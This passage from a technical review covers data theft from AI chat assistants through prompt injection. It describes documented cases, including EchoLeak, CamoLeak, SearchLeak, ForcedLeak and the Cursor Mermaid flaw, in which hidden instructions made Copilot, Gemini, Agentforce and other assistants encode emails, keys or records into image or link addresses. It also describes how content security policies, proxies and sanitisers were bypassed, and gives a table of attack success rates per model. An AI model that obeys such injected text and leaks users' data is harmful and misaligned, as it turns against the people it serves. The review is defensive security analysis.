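| Strict CSP | – | – | – | stops | stops | stops |
| Image proxy with signed addresses | – | – | – | stops | stops | stops |
| Human approval for outside content | stops | stops | stops | stops | – | stops |
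| Monitor outgoing data | – | – | – | – | – | fails |

The researchers inferred the entries from public accounts and ran no experiments. Still, the last column shows a plausible pattern, in which the four measures that stop the whole leak either limit where the browser can connect or require a person to decide. Unlike a text filter, a limit on connections applies however the model came to write the address.

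Individual entries in the table are less dependable. According to the case study's text, EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects, yet the table marks a very similar measure as failing to stop the attack. Copilot also had a CSP at the time, so the favourable entry for a strict CSP must assume an allowlist with no relaying service on it. That condition is hard to meet for a company with as many services as Microsoft.

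### What each defence leaves open

The most direct defence is to drop all external images. Google explains in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) that the sanitiser in its assistant, Gemini, identifies external image addresses and does not display the images. It concludes that EchoLeak's image route is "not applicable" to Gemini. Researchers at the security firm Tenable also observed Gemini filtering images and redirecting links through a google.com address.

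Users lose harmless pictures this way, such as product photos from a supplier's website. The sanitiser also has to recognise every way of writing an image, which Copilot's link removal failed to do, and the vendor has to build the rule into every version of the app. Even then, links can still send data out. Bing Chat's approach of allowing images from a few trusted domains keeps more pictures, but it fails if one of those domains relays data, as Teams did.

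An image proxy is a server, usually the chat provider's own, that fetches pictures for the browser so that the outside server never sees the user's browser. The proxy still has to send the image's address to the outside server, so a proxy that fetches any address on demand would also forward stolen data contained in the address. Providers can limit the proxy to addresses they have issued themselves.

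GitHub had such a proxy, called Camo, and Omer Mayraz of Legit Security found a way past it. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes the attack, which again began with instructions hidden from the user. Camo rejected addresses that GitHub had not issued, so the model could not put stolen text into a new one. The model could still leak information through its choice of valid addresses that the attacker had prepared, because Camo did not check what a series of them revealed. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* reports that Mayraz extracted cloud access keys and descriptions of unpatched flaws from private repositories. Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration* reports that GitHub turned off images in Copilot Chat on 14 August 2025 and blocked this use of Camo. The case study's table is therefore too optimistic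 about signed proxies, at least for small secrets such as passwords.

Links are harder to restrict because people want them to work. Google checks links against Safe Browsing, its list of dangerous sites, and replaces suspicious ones with a notice. The security company Checkmarx points out in *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* that this only helps if the site is already known to be malicious. According to Embrace The Red, Colab, Google's service for writing and running code, shows a confirmation page before opening an outside link. The user then has to judge the address.

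*Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why OpenAI decided that a list of trusted sites would not be enough. Many reputable sites can redirect visitors elsewhere, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

Instead, OpenAI checks the whole address. It runs a crawler, a program that records public web pages, with no access to anyone's conversations. ChatGPT can load an address automatically only if the crawler has already found that exact address. A newspaper article's address would normally pass, but one containing the shop manager's sales total would not, because it did not exist until the model wrote it. If an address fails the check, ChatGPT either looks for another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation. OpenAI calls this system Safe Url and also uses it in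 its Atlas browser and its Deep Research tool.

This check is better than one based on reputation because it tests whether the address could contain the user's data. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not establish that the page is trustworthy or that its contents are safe for a model to read. Rehberger considers it a significant improvement but notes that small amounts of information can still leak through the choice of which public pages to load, and suggests stopping the agent from requesting the same address repeatedly in one session, which would slow such a leak. Some of OpenAI's own developers might also not use the check, since the earlier version was missing from the Mac and iPhone apps.

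Anthropic also designed Claude's tool for fetching web pages to prevent this kind of leak. Willison had admired the design, but in 2026 he reported that Ayush Paul had found a flaw in it.

### Where vendors draw the line

In its 2025 statement, Microsoft treats data theft through prompt injection as a vulnerability and prefers deterministic defences, meaning rules that block an attack every time regardless of what the model does. Microsoft says it used such rules to block image leaks after a report from Rehberger, and that it took similar steps against some untrusted links.

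On 15 October 2025 Checkmarx reported to Microsoft that Copilot Chat could leak a secret from a programmer's working environment through an image. Microsoft closed the report on 4 November without a fix. In its reply, which Checkmarx reproduces, Microsoft said this was not a vulnerability because the attack needed several unusual actions by the user, did not work reliably in different environments, and triggered warnings. Microsoft also assumes that programmers review and trust the code they choose to run.

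Checkmarx calls the same leak zero-click. This is partly compatible with Microsoft's description, because Microsoft counts the steps a user must take to set up the situation, while Checkmarx counts those needed after the assistant has read the malicious text. Checkmarx concedes that getting the assistant to read that text can be complicated. Even so, the objection about trusted code is weak when the instructions come from an online article, because reading an article doesn't mean choosing to run its author's code.

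Google declined to fix a Gemini data leak that depends on the user clicking a link. Checkmarx reported on 5 October 2025 that Gemini could still produce links carrying private data. Four days later Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)", saying the risk was not severe enough to track as a security bug. This matters because Google's security team monitors and escalates the problems that it does file as vulnerabilities. Checkmarx accepts the decision but argues that Google should then warn users about the risk.

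Google's handling of images has also varied between products. When Rehberger reported the image flaw in Vertex AI, a Google service for developers, Google took 22 minutes to confirm that it was a security issue and would be fixed, according to Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI*. Willison (2025) reported in November that Google listed data exfiltration as a "known issue" in Antigravity, its new coding tool. Google's notice, quoted in a comment on Brian Lovin's site, acknowledges that the tool's rendered markdown can leak data from users' files. Google was working on fixes but would not reward researchers who reported the problem again.

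## Diagrams, SVG and raw HTML that slip past sanitisers

An answer without outside images can still contain drawings, diagrams, style rules and whole web pages. Chat applications usually protect the reader from this markup by cleaning it with a sanitiser or by escaping it so that it displays as plain text. Several of the products below had one of these defences, but it missed some kind of content or came too late.

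### Cleaning markup and showing it as text

Suppose a web page is about to display a customer's comment that contains a bold phrase, a link and a script. A sanitiser first parses the comment's text into a tree of elements. It then compares each element with an allowlist, keeping the bold phrase and the link and dropping the script. Next it checks each element's attributes, or settings. The link can keep an ordinary web address but loses any setting that would run code when someone clicks. Finally, the sanitiser writes the tree out as new markup, which the application puts on the page.

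The browser then parses this new markup separately. Browsers repair faulty markup instead of rejecting it, and if the sanitiser and the browser parse a passage differently, text that the sanitiser treated as harmless can become a working element, so developers usually use a well-tested library instead of writing their own sanitiser.

Some sanitisers use a blocklist, which removes elements known to be dangerous and keeps everything else. A blocklist breaks fewer harmless pages than an allowlist, but it misses anything its developers did not think of.

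Escaping is simpler. It replaces each angle bracket, which would otherwise mark the start of an HTML element, with a code that makes the browser display a bracket. The customer's script then appears as text and doesn't run. The bold phrase and the link stop working too, so escaping suits an answer that people only need to read, but not the shop manager's dashboard, which has to run. The correct kind of escaping also depends on where the text will go, because text that is safe in a paragraph may be unsafe inside a script or a web address.

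### Why a model's answer is harder to clean

Chat applications display a model's answer as it arrives, a few characters at a time, so that people don't have to wait. Unlike a customer's comment, which reaches the sanitiser whole, the answer may contain a half-written element when the application has to decide what to show. The safe approach is to clean everything received so far each time a new piece arrives, before the browser renders it. This takes extra computing, so developers may be tempted to clean the answer only once, at the end.

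One answer may also pass through several renderers. A markdown renderer formats the prose, while other components colour the code, typeset the formulas and draw the diagrams, each creating new markup. If the sanitiser runs before the diagram component, it checks only a block of text, because the diagram's elements do not exist yet.

An application that doesn't properly clean or escape a model's answer can expose users to XSS. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* describes a 2024 case in the chat service of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. An attacker's text led the model to write markup containing a script, and the chat page rendered it. The script ran with the signed-in user's privileges and could read their session token, which put their account at risk. The paper does not mention a fix.

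The paper classes this as reflected XSS, because the reply went straight back to the person in the conversation. If an application saves the reply in a report, a support ticket or a chat history and later shows it to someone else, the flaw becomes stored XSS, which is usually more serious because the victim only has to open a page.

### SVG is a drawing and a document

An SVG file describes shapes in markup much like HTML, defining a circle, for example, by its centre and radius. This is convenient for language models, which can write a logo or a chart as text. But unlike a JPEG or PNG, an SVG file can also contain links, style rules, scripts and passages of HTML.

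The danger of an SVG drawing depends on how the application displays it. If the application loads the file as an image, the browser draws the shapes but does not run scripts, make links clickable or fetch outside files. If the application inserts the SVG markup into the page, any active content in it has the host page's privileges. The drawing can look identical either way. Developers have a reason to insert the markup, because a chart displayed as an image cannot respond when the reader points at a bar.

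MITRE's *CVE-2025-43714* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, describes how ChatGPT, up to 30 March 2025, rendered SVG documents as part of the page instead of showing them as text in a code block. According to Cyber Security News' *ChatGPT Vulnerability Malicious images*, this happened when someone reopened a chat or shared it through a public link. The missing safeguard was therefore escaping, and anyone who opened a shared conversation was at risk.

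The two accounts differ on how serious the flaw was. MITRE describes HTML injection, in which an attacker's markup appears on the page and could display a false message or sign-in form. Cyber Security News describes stored XSS, in which the attacker's script would also run. The catalogue entry supports only HTML injection, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-43714* (2025) gives a medium severity score of 6.5 out of 10. The date in the entry is the latest at which ChatGPT was known to have the flaw, so it does not confirm a fix.

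### Diagrams that fetch pictures and carry links

Mermaid turns short text descriptions, such as a line naming two boxes and an arrow between them, into diagrams. Programmers like it because they can edit the diagram as text, and models write it easily. The description looks harmless to a sanitiser, but it can include images, links and styling that become active only once Mermaid has drawn the diagram.

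Cursor, an AI code editor, displayed Mermaid diagrams in its chat panel. Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE* reports that these diagrams could load images from outside servers without asking the user. Instructions hidden in a source code file, a web page or the output of a connected tool could make Cursor send private data to such a server by putting it in an image's address. Johann Rehberger, who found the flaw, demonstrated it with API keys, which programs use to sign in to online services, and with notes Cursor had saved about its user, but anything else in the chat's context was also at risk. The user had little chance to notice, because all that appeared was the finished diagram.

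Rehberger reported the flaw on 30 June 2025. Cursor resolved it within a week and included the fix in version 1.3, available from 29 July. But GCVE's *CVE-2025-61589* (2025) states that researchers later found further ways around the fix, which Cursor closed in version 1.7. Neither account describes what Cursor changed, but the first fix evidently did not stop diagrams from contacting outside servers altogether, since researchers could still get around it.

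MITRE's *Cursor's Mermaid Diagram Tool is Vulnerable to an Arbitrary Image Fetch* (2025) gives the first flaw an official severity score of 4.4, on the assumption that an attacker needs a high level of prior access. The later entry gives 5.9, on the assumption that no prior access is needed. The later assumption is more realistic, because an attacker only had to get the model to read some text.

Adam Logue, a security researcher, found a related flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Red Hot Cyber's *A serious bug in Microsoft 365 Copilot leads to data exfiltration* (2025) describes. The attack began when an employee asked Copilot to summarise a spreadsheet containing hidden instructions. Copilot instead looked up the employee's recent emails and drew a Mermaid diagram that resembled a login button. The button was a link with the contents of the emails encoded in its address. An employee who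 thought the document required a login would click the button, which would send the emails to the attacker.

Unlike the Cursor flaw, this one required the employee to click, but the diagram gave them a plausible reason to do so. The failed safeguard was again in the diagram component, which let the model's output set both a link's appearance and its destination. Logue reported the complete attack on 15 August 2025. Microsoft had trouble reproducing it at first. By September it had fixed the flaw by removing clickable links from Copilot's diagrams. According to daily.dev, a news service for programmers, Logue received no reward because Microsoft's reward programme did not cover Copilot at the time.

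Microsoft's fix is good because it does not depend on recognising a malicious link. Copilot can still draw a flowchart, and users lose only the ability to click on it.

### A preview that blocked one kind of fetch

In autumn 2025 Rehberger noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot had begun to preview HTML inside the chat. Its sanitiser removed image tags, evidently to stop the leaks that the previous section describes. But it left style rules in place, and these can also fetch files, such as a background picture or a font. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* explains that this was enough to send data out. The CSP did not reliably stop it, partly because the policy differed between the Microsoft products that contained Copilot.

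As a second safeguard, Copilot showed the HTML as code by default, so the user apparently had to choose the preview. Rehberger found that hidden instructions could make Copilot open the preview without the user choosing it. In one demonstration, an employee opened a shared Word document and typed a greeting to Copilot, which then found an email and leaked its contents. Copilot could have leaked anything the employee could access.

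Rehberger also showed that hidden instructions could enter Copilot's long-term memory, so the leak would recur in later conversations until the user deleted the false memory. Microsoft reported that it had fixed the memory problem on 6 December 2025. The preview fix took longer, from the first report on 16 October 2025 to 5 March 2026.

An allowlist would probably have worked better for Microsoft here. A sanitiser that kept only headings, paragraphs, tables and a few harmless style settings would have dropped the font request along with everything else not on its list, though some previews would have looked plainer.

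### SearchLeak: cleaning the answer too late

SearchLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise's search tool, which finds information in an organisation's email, calendars and files. Microsoft's defence neutralised the dangerous markup only after the browser had acted on it. *SearchLeak* (2026), by Varonis, the security firm that discovered the flaw, describes three weaknesses that the attack needed.

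The first concerned the link that started the attack. It led to a real microsoft.com address, so tools that block suspicious links were unlikely to stop it, and it carried text for Copilot's search box. Copilot should have treated this text only as a search query, but it also followed the instructions in the text. It searched the victim's mailbox and began to write an answer that included an image whose address contained the information it had found.

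Microsoft had expected that Copilot's answers might contain dangerous HTML, so its software put the output inside a code block to make the browser show any markup as text. But it did this only after Copilot had finished writing. While the answer was still arriving, the unprotected markup was briefly part of the page, and the browser requested the image as soon as it appeared. The code block was added too late to stop the request.

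This is a race condition, meaning that the outcome depends on which of two events happens first. It is easy to miss in testing because the finished answer shows the markup as harmless text, so a tester could reasonably conclude that the protection worked. To catch the problem, a test would have to record what the browser requested while the answer was arriving.

The third weakness was in the CSP, which allowed the image request because it went to Bing. Bing then contacted the attacker's server, much as Teams had done in EchoLeak.

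The victim had to click once but didn't have to type anything. Copilot then searched with the victim's access, so without signing in, the attacker could obtain the subject lines and contents of emails, meeting details, and files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage services. Emails often contain one-time security codes, so the theft could also have helped the attacker get into the victim's other accounts.

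The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical but scored it 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* mentions no known attacks outside the research demonstration. Varonis does not describe the fix, but it advises developers to clean a model's output when displaying it and to treat a partly written answer as untrusted.

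On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three more zero-click ways of extracting data from Microsoft 365 Copilot.

### Whether the model will refuse

Sanitising would matter less if models reliably refused to carry out an attacker's instructions. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* discusses eight classic web flaws that can return when an application trusts a model's output, but tests only one, server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests that the attacker could not send directly. The test offers some evidence about refusal for a related flaw, but the paper did not test XSS, so it does not show how often models write dangerous markup.

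The researchers built a concert ticket website with a chatbot that could fetch web addresses. The chatbot ran on the same machine as an administration system, so it could reach that system even though outsiders could not. In four tests, an attacker typed instructions into the chat. In a fifth, the attacker hid them in a concert review, which the chatbot read when an ordinary user asked about the event.

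The researchers tried each attack ten times on each of seven models in April 2026. They ran the four direct attacks against a chatbot with ordinary instructions. The last row of the table shows the results of the hidden review against a chatbot with stricter instructions, which were to refuse any address not on a list of permitted ones.

| Successful attacks out of ten | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 Coder 480B | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-oss 120B | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
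|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect another service | 10 | 9 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read private records | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Change records | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Change records without a visible reply | 10 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden review, stricter instructions | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The website was the same for every model, but the results ranged from complete success to complete failure. A developer who switched to a cheaper model could therefore make an application much less safe without changing its code. Gemini's results also show that a model may refuse one harmful request but carry out another that is arguably worse.

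The stricter instructions stopped all the direct attacks on every model. The hidden review, which had succeeded six times out of ten on Llama and five on GPT-oss with ordinary instructions, succeeded every time on Llama and never on GPT-oss with the stricter ones. The paper concludes that the stricter instructions made the attack on Llama more effective, but the researchers also added text to the review to get around the new rules, so the instructions may not be the cause. Either way, listing the permitted addresses only in the model's instructions did not restrain Llama.

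The zeros for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are encouraging but weaker evidence than they look. All ten attempts took place in one conversation, where an early refusal could make later ones more likely, and Claude's refusals became shorter as the attempts continued. The attacks were also fairly simple, with no attempt to improve them against the models that refused.

The paper recommends putting the main defence in the application's own code, where it works regardless of what the model does. For XSS, this means escaping or sanitising the output before display. Telling the model not to write HTML is at most an extra precaution. Ready-made tools may not cover this. The researchers examined Guardrails AI, a collection of checks for model output, and found only one check that directly matched their cases, which was for database queries.

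### OWASP's advice on model output

OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language model applications gives similar advice under "improper output handling". OWASP advises developers to treat the model like any other user and check its output before another part of the system acts on it. It also recommends encoding output for the place where people will see it, and using a strict CSP to limit the damage if unsafe output gets through.

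A chat application has to apply this advice several times to one answer, because the prose, the code block and the diagram go to different components, and each component's output needs its own check. SearchLeak shows that timing also matters, because output is still dangerous if the application encodes it correctly but a second too late.

Developers may have trouble finding earlier cases to learn from. Singh and colleagues link improper output handling to two standard categories of software weakness, one of which is failure to encode or escape output. The public records of the flaws in ChatGPT, Cursor and Copilot Search use other categories. INCIBE files the ChatGPT flaw under command injection, and Microsoft described SearchLeak the same way. The first Cursor entry is labelled server-side request forgery, although the user's own editor displayed the picture, and the second is labelled exposure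 of sensitive information. A search of the databases for escaping failures would miss all four entries.

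## Content security policies and the domains they trust

The EchoLeak and SearchLeak attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot both got data out through a Microsoft service that the company's content security policy (CSP) allowed. A browser enforcing a CSP only checks each address against a list, so the protection depends on what the listed domains do with the requests they receive.

### How a browser applies a policy

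A policy consists of rules called directives. Each directive covers one kind of activity, such as loading pictures, and lists the sources the browser may use for it. A source can be the page's own origin, a single domain, or a domain with all its subdomains. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the current draft of the standard, defines more than twenty directives. These six matter most for a generated page:

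| Directive | What it controls |
|---|---|
| default-src | Any kind of loading for which the policy has no specific directive |
| script-src | Which scripts may run, including script written directly into the page |
| img-src | Where pictures may come from |
| connect-src | Which servers a script may contact to send or receive data |
| frame-src | Which other pages this page may embed |
| form-action | Where forms may send what people type |

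When a page tries to load a picture, the browser looks for img-src in the policy. If it finds one, it uses only that list. Otherwise it uses default-src, and if that is missing too, it allows the request. The browser does not combine the two lists, so a developer who allows a domain under default-src and then writes a separate list for pictures has to repeat the domain there. The browser makes this check before the request leaves the computer, and again each time a server redirects the request to another address.

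The online guide *Content Security Policy (CSP)* explains that default-src is a fallback only for directives that control loading. The form-action directive is not one of these, so if a developer sets default-src to allow nothing but forgets to set form-action, a form on the page can still submit to any server. This mistake is easy to make because the policy looks as strict as it could be.

The server can send a policy in a header, which arrives before the page, or the developer can write it into the page in a meta tag. W3C prefers the header. A meta tag has no effect on anything above it in the page, and it cannot hold certain directives, including those that sandbox the page and control which sites may embed it. The tag is convenient for a chat application, which can add it to the top of a page that the model has just written. If a page has several policies, a request must satisfy all of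 them, so adding a policy can only tighten the limits.

Developers can also test a policy in report-only mode, in which the browser reports violations without blocking anything. These reports could help a provider notice an attempted leak, but they might also contain the stolen data, because under the standard a report includes most of the address that the page tried to reach. W3C warns that attackers can control some of the text in these reports, and advises developers to escape it before displaying it.

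### A policy for the sales dashboard

Suppose the shop puts the manager's dashboard on its own server, with the scripts and styles in separate files. A developer might send this policy with it:

```
default-src 'none';
script-src 'self' charts.example;
style-src 'self';
img-src 'self';
connect-src sales.example;
form-action 'none'
```

Here 'self' means the dashboard's own origin, 'none' means no source at all, and the domains are invented. The policy follows W3C's suggestion to begin by allowing nothing and then add only what the page needs. Apart from loading its own script and style files, the dashboard makes six requests:

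| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Load a charting library from charts.example | Allowed | script-src lists the domain |
| Show the shop's logo from the dashboard's own server | Allowed | img-src includes 'self' |
| Fetch this month's sales from sales.example | Allowed | connect-src lists the domain |
| Show a product photo from supplier.example | Blocked | img-src does not list the domain |
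| Embed a map of the shop's branches from maps.example | Blocked | There is no frame-src, so default-src applies |
| Send a stock order through a form to orders.example | Blocked | form-action allows no destination |

The three blocked requests are all harmless. The same rules would also block an image whose URL sent the sales total to a stranger's server. The browser cannot distinguish that image from the product photo because it checks only whether each domain is on the list, and neither is.

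The manager misses the photos, so the developer adds supplier.example to img-src. The photo now appears, and the other five decisions stay the same. Scripts from the supplier still cannot run, because script-src does not list the domain. But the dashboard may now request any picture address on supplier.example, including one that contains last month's total, which would then appear in the supplier's log. The standard also allows the page to prefetch files (load them in advance) from any server in any of the policy's lists, so the change permits slightly more than pictures.

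The risk is modest if the supplier is trustworthy and the domain holds only photos, but much greater if the domain also offers a public service that lets outsiders collect what it receives. The developer could instead copy the photos to the dashboard's own server and leave the policy unchanged.

In many generated pages, unlike this one, the model writes the script directly into the page. The policy above would block such inline script. W3C advises developers not to allow all inline script, because an attacker's script would then run too. That advice is hard to follow in an artifact and would achieve less there, because the model wrote all of the page's own script, including any lines that an outsider influenced. A CSP on an artifact therefore mainly limits the connections the page can make.

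Someone also has to decide which connections a new page needs. In May 2026 Willison built an experiment in which the sandboxed page notifies the page around it when a connection is blocked. The outer page then prompts the user to allow or refuse that domain, and reloads the sandboxed page if the user allows it. This would help when harmless previews fail to load, but the user has to make a security decision based on a domain name. A manager who saw supplier.example in the prompt would sensibly agree, but could not know what else the supplier runs on that domain.

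### Trusted domains that outsiders can use

Large companies often run many services on one domain, and a policy that allows the domain for one service also allows the others. Some of these services store what they receive, forward it to another server, or show it to other people. An attacker who can use such a service doesn't need to bypass the browser's check.

Google Bard, which later became Gemini, had this problem in 2023. Bard had just gained the ability to read a user's email and documents, so it could come across text written by strangers. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes how Johann Rehberger and two other researchers found that Google's policy blocked images from outside servers but allowed them from any subdomain of Google's main domain. Anyone could run a small program on one of those subdomains, and Rehberger's program recorded the data it received. Instructions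 in a shared document could then make Bard send the user's conversation to that program without the user clicking anything.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 19 September 2023, and Google confirmed a fix a month later. Google did not change the policy, and pictures still loaded, so Rehberger inferred that Google had begun to filter what Bard could put into a picture's address. Such a filter would block the reported attack, but the defence would then depend on a filter whose workings Google did not publish instead of a fixed rule in the browser. Willison wondered how well the filter would block variations of the attack.

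Writer.com, an AI writing service for companies, made a similar mistake with a domain it did not control. Its policy allowed images from a hosting network where any paying customer can put files, so an attacker could become a trusted source by renting space there. This put users' uploaded documents at risk. Willison reports that researchers told Writer about the problem on 29 November 2023, and Writer replied six days later that it did not consider it a security issue. The leak appeared to be fixed by 18 December, though Willison mentions no published explanation.

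A policy can also fail without wildcards, the entries that allow every subdomain at once. Superhuman, an email application, allowed a specific Google subdomain that people use for documents. According to PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, another Google service on the same subdomain could store data sent to it in the address of a request. When a user asked Superhuman's assistant to summarise recent mail, instructions in a malicious message could make the assistant display a picture that sent the contents of other messages to that service, even if the user had not opened the malicious message.

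The researchers extracted the full text of several emails in one response, including financial, legal and medical information. In another test, they extracted parts of more than 40 emails. PromptArmor reported the flaw on Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman turned off the vulnerable features on Monday 8 December and released its first patch the next day. It released more patches as the researchers reported related problems, and the two companies disclosed the flaw on 12 January 2026. PromptArmor does not describe the patches, but it rates Superhuman's response among the best it has seen for an AI flaw.

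PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes another attack that used the same Google service. A malicious email could make Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work, send out the other emails it was reviewing. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 21 April 2026, and OpenAI had fixed it by the time of publication on 21 May. PromptArmor does not mention a CSP, so this may not have been another over-broad policy. The case does show that a service on a reputable domain can remain useful to attackers after one vendor has dealt with it, since Superhuman's fix did not protect OpenAI's users.

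Developers can narrow an entry by naming a folder as well as a domain, but if a server redirects the request, the browser checks only the new domain, not the folder. W3C made this compromise so that malicious sites could not use policies to discover private addresses. A policy also cannot control what a server does after it receives a request. It would block a redirect to an unlisted server, but it did not stop Bing from fetching an outside address for SearchLeak, because the browser contacted only Bing.

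Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because researchers usually write only about the policies they get past. The cases do suggest that a domain is a poor choice for an allowlist if the public can create accounts, upload files, run code or collect responses there. Much of what large technology companies offer fits that description.

### An expired domain and a second list

Salesforce's policy failed because it allowed a domain that no longer belonged to anyone. Companies use Salesforce to keep customer records, which its Agentforce assistants can read. In an attack the security firm Noma named ForcedLeak, an outsider put instructions into a web form for prospective customers. When an employee later asked Agentforce about that entry, the assistant followed the instructions and added a picture whose URL contained other prospective customers' email addresses.

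The policy should have stopped the picture from loading, but one of the permitted domains, which appeared from its name to belong to Salesforce, had expired and was for sale. Noma's researchers registered it and received the data on their own server. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, quotes Noma's view that without this step the theft "would have been impossible". If so, a correct policy would have stopped the attack even though the model did what the attacker wanted.

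A CSP identifies a server by its domain name, so the browser will still allow content from that domain after its owner changes. Someone at the company has to keep renewing each domain or remove it from the policy, possibly years after the developer who added it has left.

Besides correcting the list, Salesforce added a control called Trusted URLs, which checks addresses in the assistant's output against an allowlist. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 and Salesforce introduced the control on 8 September, more than two weeks before the flaw became public. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Salesforce also took back the expired domain.

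PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* describes how the Agentforce chat handles addresses that are not on the list of trusted domains. Before the answer appears, Salesforce's software replaces each such address in pictures, links, embedded pages and style rules with a short notice of the removal. The browser never receives the address, so it cannot request it.

No directive in W3C's CSP standard limits where an ordinary link may take a person who clicks it, so a correct policy would not have stopped an attacker from using a link instead of an image. Trusted URLs deals with both by removing the address. This also gives Salesforce a second chance to catch a bad address if the browser's policy contains a mistake, at least when the two lists do not share that mistake.

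TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that the change was mandatory and that administrators at companies using Agentforce had to list every external domain their agents needed or risk disruption. An administrator under pressure to restore a broken feature might well add a broad entry. PromptArmor advises against wildcards that cover sites where the public can post content, and suggests allowing images from a listed domain only if administrators expect them. It also notes that the control does not restrict the tools an agent can use, which need other safeguards such as human approval.

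Glean's *Untrusted URL monitoring* describes a check that depends less on a list of domains. Glean, a search assistant for companies, keeps an address if a trusted tool returned it, the user typed it, or it is on a trusted domain. It treats an address that appears nowhere in the conversation or in any tool's results as the model's invention. Like OpenAI's Safe Url system, this check can catch an address that the model made up to carry stolen data. However, Glean accepts any address on a trusted domain, so an administrator who trusted a domain like the one in Superhuman's policy would weaken the check in the same way.

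### Whether a page can remove its own policy

A policy in a meta tag is part of the page it restricts, and scripts can normally change any part of a page. If a chat application puts untrusted script in the same document as the policy, its developers need to know whether the script could remove the policy by deleting the tag.

Willison (2026), in *Can JavaScript Escape a CSP Meta Tag Inside an Iframe?*, tested this in April while building a personal version of Claude's artifacts, to avoid setting up a separate domain for the generated pages. Each test page ran in a sandboxed iframe that allowed scripts, with the policy in a meta tag at the top. The scripts tried to remove the tag, change its contents and replace the whole document. Willison also tried sending the frame to a data URL, an address that contains the full contents of a page. The policy stayed in force every time in both Firefox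 and Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based.

The W3C standard gives good reason to expect that a script can't loosen a policy set in a page's meta tag. The browser applies the policy as soon as it reads the tag, and later changes to the tag have no effect. A script could add a second tag, but the browser would enforce both policies. A page that gets its contents from the original page rather than from a server inherits a copy of the original policy. W3C included this rule to stop a page from escaping its limits by opening a new frame and filling it with its own code.

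Willison's results support a simple and useful defence, within limits. The tests covered two browser families, but not Safari, and looked only at whether a script can remove the policy. The application also has to put the meta tag above all of the model's markup, because the browser may already have loaded anything that comes before it. A meta tag with the same list of domains would not have protected Superhuman, because that list already allowed the attacker's request.

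### What the standard was designed to cover

W3C describes a CSP as a way to reduce the harm from injected content, and says it is "not intended as a first line of defense". Chat applications have often relied on it for more than this. In Bard, Superhuman and Agentforce, the model had already followed the attacker's instructions and the application had already displayed the result, so only the policy could still stop the leak.

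W3C briefly explains in the standard that a policy can reduce exfiltration by listing the servers a page may contact, if it meets two conditions. The policy must include default-src, because some kinds of request have no specific directive. Every list must also be restrictive, because a policy that blocks everything except images, but allows images from anywhere, gives almost no protection against leaks.

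Much of the effort behind the CSP standard has gone into preventing cross-site scripting (XSS). W3C calls deploying an effective policy against XSS "a challenge" and cites *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, a 2016 study by Google researchers of policies on real websites. Lists of permitted script domains were already a large part of the problem then. According to W3C, such lists are hard to get right for big hosting networks, and the more exhaustive ones are brittle and difficult to maintain.

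Strict CSP, the alternative W3C recommends, approves individual scripts instead of domains. Each time the server sends the page, it puts a new random value in the policy and attaches the same value to the scripts it intends to run. The browser won't run a script without the value. A fingerprint of each script's contents can be used instead of the random value. On a chat application's host page, this could stop a script the model wrote into an answer, like the one in the DeepSeek case, as long as none of the approved scripts loaded it.

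Strict CSP would not have prevented the leaks in Bard, Superhuman or Agentforce. W3C's example strict policies have no image rules and no default-src, so according to W3C they cannot reduce exfiltration. A chat provider could follow the advice on scripts and still let images load from any server. The provider also needs a short list of permitted connections, and it has to know what each domain does to choose them.

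A content security policy also cannot block requests made outside the user's browser, because it restricts only what the browser does when it displays the answer. Besides the flaw in its policy, Superhuman's assistant had a web search feature that could open any address, and PromptArmor showed that an attacker could use it to send email contents to any server. Superhuman had to fix that feature separately because the policy did not apply to its requests.

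Trusted Types, which W3C is developing as a companion standard, helps developers clean markup before it enters a page. A web application's scripts often build parts of the page from text, and at each of those points an attacker's text could become working markup. If the developer turns Trusted Types on, the browser rejects ordinary text there and accepts only values from functions the developer has approved, such as a sanitiser. If a programmer added a diagram component to a chat application and forgot to clean its output, the diagram would not appear, which would reveal the mistake safely. The browser does not check how well the approved function works, so if a sanitiser removed pictures but not style rules, like the one in Copilot's preview, the style rules would still reach the page.

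## Sandboxes for generated pages, and how they have failed

If the code in the shop manager's dashboard runs in the host page, it can read the manager's signed-in session, even when a good list of permitted connections stops it from contacting a stranger's server. Chat applications therefore put generated pages in a sandbox, which usually has four layers: a separate origin for the generated code, an iframe with reduced permissions, a strict policy inside the iframe, and a narrow channel for messages to the host page.

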